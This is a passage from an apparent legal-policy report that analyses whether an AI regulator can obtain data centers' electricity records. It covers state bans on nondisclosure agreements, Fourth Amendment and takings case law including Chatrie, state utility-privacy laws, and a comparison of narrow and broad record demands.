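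Two states have rules in force. Florida's governor signed Senate Bill 484 on May 7. A company in Florida can ask a development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, and most companies can then get an extension of up to 12 months. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) removes the extension for data centers. If the shell company made its request on January 10, 2027, the protection would end by January 10, 2028, perhaps before the site drew any power. Earlier versions of the bill went further on NDAs, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Data Centers and Infrastructure*, and the sponsor told the Miami Herald that he would return to the issue next session.

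Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's executive order of August 18 bans NDAs between data-center developers and state agencies and directs the environmental agency to publish a map of all proposed data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). The order does not stop townships from signing NDAs, and a later governor could revoke it.

Delaware's position is less clear. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported on August 21 that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed limits on data-center NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data-center transparency measure. *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would ban NDAs that hide data centers of 100 MW or more. *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (WGMD, 2026) lists four energy bills that the governor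 signed on August 26, and Senate Bill 312 is not among them.

The other bills are proposals:

- **New Jersey.** The Senate passed S-4304 in October, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reports. It would bar NDAs that keep proposed data centers out of public review.
- **Pennsylvania.** Senate Bill 1408 would extend the ban to local governments. A committee approved it around October 1, according to NCPA Staff's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026).
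- **Minnesota.** A House bill that reached the floor in March would cover local governments' staff and consultants as well as elected officials. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4548* (2026), the Senate's version, covers only elected officials, so it would not have stopped North Mankato's development director from signing.
- **North Dakota.** A bill would ban NDAs for industrial projects, but an amendment would still allow them for information that state law already makes confidential, as News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* explains. A site's electricity use could fall within that exception if it counted as a trade secret.

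Most of the bans on NDAs are still bills, so McGuireWoods seems premature in telling its clients that "the NDA era is ending" and that choosing sites in secret is no longer viable. The bans are also aimed at government bodies. They might cover a city-owned utility, but a privately owned one, which would hold the interconnection file and the meter readings, could keep signing NDAs with its large customers.

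## The Fourth Amendment and utility-record privacy

A nondisclosure agreement cannot defeat a valid order for records, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, can make an order invalid. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find such evidence. An AI regulator would rarely have probable cause, since it might want the sample site's readings only to check a developer's report. Agencies' powers to demand electricity data would therefore be little use if every demand needed a warrant.

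### The argument for access without a warrant

The argument has four steps:

1. Officials conduct a search if they intrude on someone's property or reasonable expectation of privacy, and otherwise they generally do not.
2. People generally have no such expectation about information that they voluntarily give to a business, which keeps it in its own records. This is the third-party doctrine.
3. A utility's readings are records of this kind, because the utility makes them with its own meter, keeps them and uses them to write bills.
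4. A government that gets the readings from the utility has therefore not searched the customer, so it needs no warrant.

The second step comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

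The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012) extended the argument to electricity records. The Drug Enforcement Administration suspected people at three homes in Alaska of producing drugs. It sent the local electric cooperative an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without first going to a judge, for the customers' names, payment details and power use over more than 14 months. Power use was relevant because lamps for growing marijuana use a lot of electricity. The cooperative refused because its policy was to keep members' records confidential, but a trial judge ordered it to comply.

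The appeals court, which covers the western states, agreed with the judge. It treated the readings as the cooperative's own business records, no more private than the bank records in *Miller*. It said a company's promise of confidentiality might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena, but the cooperative had not shown that it had any such agreement with its customers. The sample site's shell company may well have such an agreement in its NDA with the utility. But if the NDA has the usual exception for disclosures required by law, the utility has not promised to resist a subpoena.

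The third step is the easiest to challenge. A household can hardly choose to live without electricity, so it is hard to say that it shares its readings voluntarily. Frequent readings also reveal far more than the monthly totals on older bills.

### Household readings after *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to look for heat from growing lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the image showed only which parts of the house were warm, because every detail of the inside of a home is private. Electricity readings can reveal similar information. But the agent collected the heat data himself, whereas a utility already has its readings, so *Kyllo* did not change the third-party doctrine. Investigators had also used the suspect's utility bills, but the Court ruled only on the camera.

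*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a suspect's cell-phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because location records are much more revealing than bank records and anyone who carries a phone creates them. It called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

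Two months later, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Residents had objected to new electricity meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the data was a search, since it could show when people were home and what appliances they used. The third-party doctrine did not apply because the city owned the utility, so there was no third party between the residents and the government.

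However, the court found the search reasonable without a warrant because the city collected the data to run its grid rather than to prosecute anyone, and did not give readings to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave officials outside the utility easier access to them. An AI regulator would want both more frequent readings and easier access, but for data centers rather than homes.

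### What *Chatrie* changes

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a robbery at a credit union in Virginia. The police used a warrant to get location data from Google for phones near the building around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes. On June 29, the Court held by 6 to 3 that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's data and Google stored it. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

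The government had argued that two hours of data was too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that where the amendment applies, it applies regardless of how much information the government gets. So if the amendment protects a household's 15-minute readings, a regulator cannot avoid its requirements by asking for one afternoon of readings instead of a year's worth.

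The decision also narrows the third-party doctrine. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find a two-part test in the decision: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. Household interval data probably meets the first part, for the reasons the judges gave in the Naperville case. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Customers expect a utility to use their readings for billing, which makes the readings more like bank records than a phone's location log. But a household that pays the same price at all hours needs to share only its monthly total, and it has no obvious reason to want the utility to see its interval readings.

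Agencies can no longer assume that a subpoena avoids these questions. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that ordering a company to produce documents is never a search. The majority replied that the Court had already rejected that view in *Carpenter*. If a customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a record, the government may therefore need a warrant to get it from the utility.

The blog TeachPrivacy calls this the "slow death" of the third-party doctrine. That may be right for data on people's phones, but the majority distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them. The Alaska decision therefore still binds federal trial courts in the western states on ordinary consumption records, unless the appeals court reconsiders it.

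Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the privacy test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He noted that Google's terms called the data "your" information and let users edit or delete it. His approach could help a data center in Texas, because state law there treats meter data as the customer's property and Gorsuch cited a scholar who reads the Amendment's word "effects" to include commercial goods. But a customer cannot edit or delete a utility's readings, and no other justice joined his opinion. The majority accepted that property law can inform what people reasonably expect to keep private, so the Texas law might also help under its test.

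### How much of this protects a data center

The cases that limit access to records are about homes and people's movements, and the meter at the sample site records neither. The shell company also negotiated for its connection, knows that the utility measures its use, and pays according to the readings. The AI developer is further removed from the records because it is not the utility's customer.

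National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* tells businesses that *Chatrie* gives them stronger grounds to resist broad demands. That is plausible for a technology company facing a demand for its users' locations, but much less plausible for a landlord that wants to hide how much electricity its buildings use.

The main precedent on corporate records is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission required salt companies to file reports showing that they had obeyed an order about their pricing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. An agency does not need probable cause to demand a company's records. It may investigate on suspicion alone, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. But the inquiry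 must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be definite enough, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

Relevance is usually easy to show. In the Alaska case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that records can be relevant even if they clear a suspect. It compared the bills of a suspected marijuana grower in an earlier case, $251 to $687 a month, with a neighborhood average of $78 to $95. An AI regulator could similarly compare the bills of a supposed warehouse with those of real ones. Authority is harder to show if the regulator has no statutory power over electricity records.

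Judges also have limited room to refuse enforcement. In *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026), issued six weeks after *Chatrie*, the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had quashed (cancelled) an administrative subpoena from the Justice Department to a telehealth practice. One of the three appeals judges dissented.

A company that receives a demand must still have a chance to contest it before it faces a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court said an administrative subpoena would have solved the problem, because the hotel could then ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before complying. A few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, get less protection, but the Court refused to add hotels to that group and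 would probably refuse to add data centers.

For an AI regulator, *Patel* is mostly a rule about procedure. A letter that gives the utility two weeks to object should satisfy it, but a law that let inspectors walk into a control room and copy files, with an immediate fine for any refusal, would not. The EIA's power to inspect business premises has a similar limit. If the sample site's operator turned an inspector away, the agency would probably need a court's approval to enter.

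Officials can make some observations of an industrial site without permission. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency hired a photographer to fly over a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan after the company refused an inspection. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that the photography was not a search, because the open areas of a large plant do not have the privacy of a home's yard. By that reasoning, an agency could photograph the sample site's turbines and cooling towers from a plane.

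The Court also set a limit that could matter for very detailed electricity data, saying that a device that penetrated a building's walls to record trade secrets would raise much more serious questions. A developer could argue that a fast power recorder does something similar, since the data may show when a training run starts, pauses and ends. An opponent could reply that the utility takes its readings outside the buildings, from power that it supplies. *Dow* does not settle which argument is right.

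### When publishing a reading takes property

A developer might also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Once the government publishes a secret, the owner can no longer keep competitors from using it, which can destroy its value.

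Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides. The result depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

- Before late 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so the company had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data secret.
- From then until the fall of 1978, the law protected data that a company marked as a trade secret. Disclosing that data, or using it to evaluate a competitor's product, could be a taking.
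- After that, the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. A company that still applied to register a pesticide had accepted those terms.

A regulator that reads the sample site's interval data and keeps it secret probably hasn't taken any property, because the data keeps its value. Publishing the data is more likely to be a taking, especially if the regulator promised to keep it confidential. The usual remedy is payment afterward, so a takings claim would rarely stop a regulator from obtaining the data.

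The government could reduce the risk by stating its terms before a developer builds. For example, a law might require any site connecting at 50 MW or more to accept publication of its annual electricity use. But a state cannot justify every disclosure this way. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette companies' ingredient lists. The court found that the companies had not voluntarily exchanged their secrets for the right to sell cigarettes there. A developer could make the same argument about its right to buy electricity, and its case would be much stronger against publishing interval readings than against publishing a single annual total.

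### State laws stricter than the Constitution

States may protect records that the Fourth Amendment does not. California did so in a case about the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility. According to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the petitioners, SMUD helped the police for more than a decade to search residents' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspicion of any particular resident.

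The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) gave police the names, addresses and electricity use of customers in entire ZIP codes in response to repeated requests. California's Public Utilities Code requires public utilities to keep such data confidential. SMUD relied on an exception for ongoing investigations, but its own request form had the claim of an ongoing investigation already printed on it. On January 8, 2026, in *Asian American Liberation Network v. Sacramento Municipal Utility District*, the Sacramento County Superior Court ordered SMUD to stop giving police ZIP-code data unless there was an ongoing investigation.

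The residents won only under the statute. The judge rejected their claim under the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and granted no relief against the city or its police chief. Under the order, SMUD may still answer a request about one customer in a real investigation. As a trial-court judgment, it does not bind other courts, but it is a useful warning to any agency planning regular bulk requests, because a utility may break the law by cooperating even where the Constitution allows it.

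Washington State, which has many data centers near its hydroelectric dams, is stricter in another way. Before a city-owned utility or public utility district may show the police a customer's records, the police must state in writing that they suspect a particular person of a crime and reasonably believe the records would help. Running a 200 MW data center is not a crime, so the police could not get records this way for routine AI oversight. The rule might not apply to an AI regulator that was not a law-enforcement agency.

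### Three demands compared

Suppose an AI regulator has a statutory power to demand records for its own work, without a warrant. It could use that power narrowly or broadly:

| | One named site's annual use | One named site's second-by-second data | Annual use of every customer above 10 MW in a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One number | About 31.5 million readings a year | One number per customer |
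| Specific enough? | Yes | Yes, for a limited period | If the law allows demands about unnamed customers |
| What it reveals | The site's total use | The timing of its work | Which sites are large |
| Trade-secret claim | Weak | Strong | Weak for most customers |

The first demand, for an annual total, is legally the safest. It names one customer, as the subpoena in Alaska named three addresses, and the regulator can easily explain its relevance if it wants to check a figure the developer has reported. The total, 1,314 GWh, doesn't reveal when the site trained a model. Even if courts extend *Chatrie* to some business records, they are unlikely to start with the annual electricity use of a factory-sized customer.

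Second-by-second data from the same site would probably also survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if the utility already had it and could contest the demand. But many utilities would not have it. If the regulator made a utility install a new recorder, it would be ordering surveillance for its own purposes instead of asking for an existing business record, and the third-party doctrine would fit much less well. One reading a second is also only half the rate that Kimpson and colleagues needed to identify training runs, so the regulator could face the strongest objections and still not learn what it wanted to know. It would do better to seek a court order for a short period of faster recording, with a protective order to keep the results from competitors.

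The statewide demand raises few privacy concerns, because 10 MW is roughly the draw of 8,000 homes. It is weak because it covers hospitals, paper mills and other businesses that have nothing to do with AI. In an earlier case that the Ninth Circuit discussed in its Alaska decision, the immigration service demanded records on any undocumented people, none of them named, at a labor camp where 150 families lived. The court in that case quashed the subpoena because the immigration statute did not authorize demands about unknown people. An AI regulator with only a general power to investigate could lose for the same reason. In a state with a law like California's, the utilities might also have to refuse the demand.

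A law that requires utilities to report every customer above a fixed size would be much safer than a subpoena to each utility. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a similar rule, which made them report cash transactions above $10,000. A threshold in megawatts would work the same way and leave officials no discretion over whom to include. The law should also name the regulator as a permitted recipient of the data. Without such a law, the regulator is better off asking about one site at a time, even though the developer may then learn which site is under investigation.
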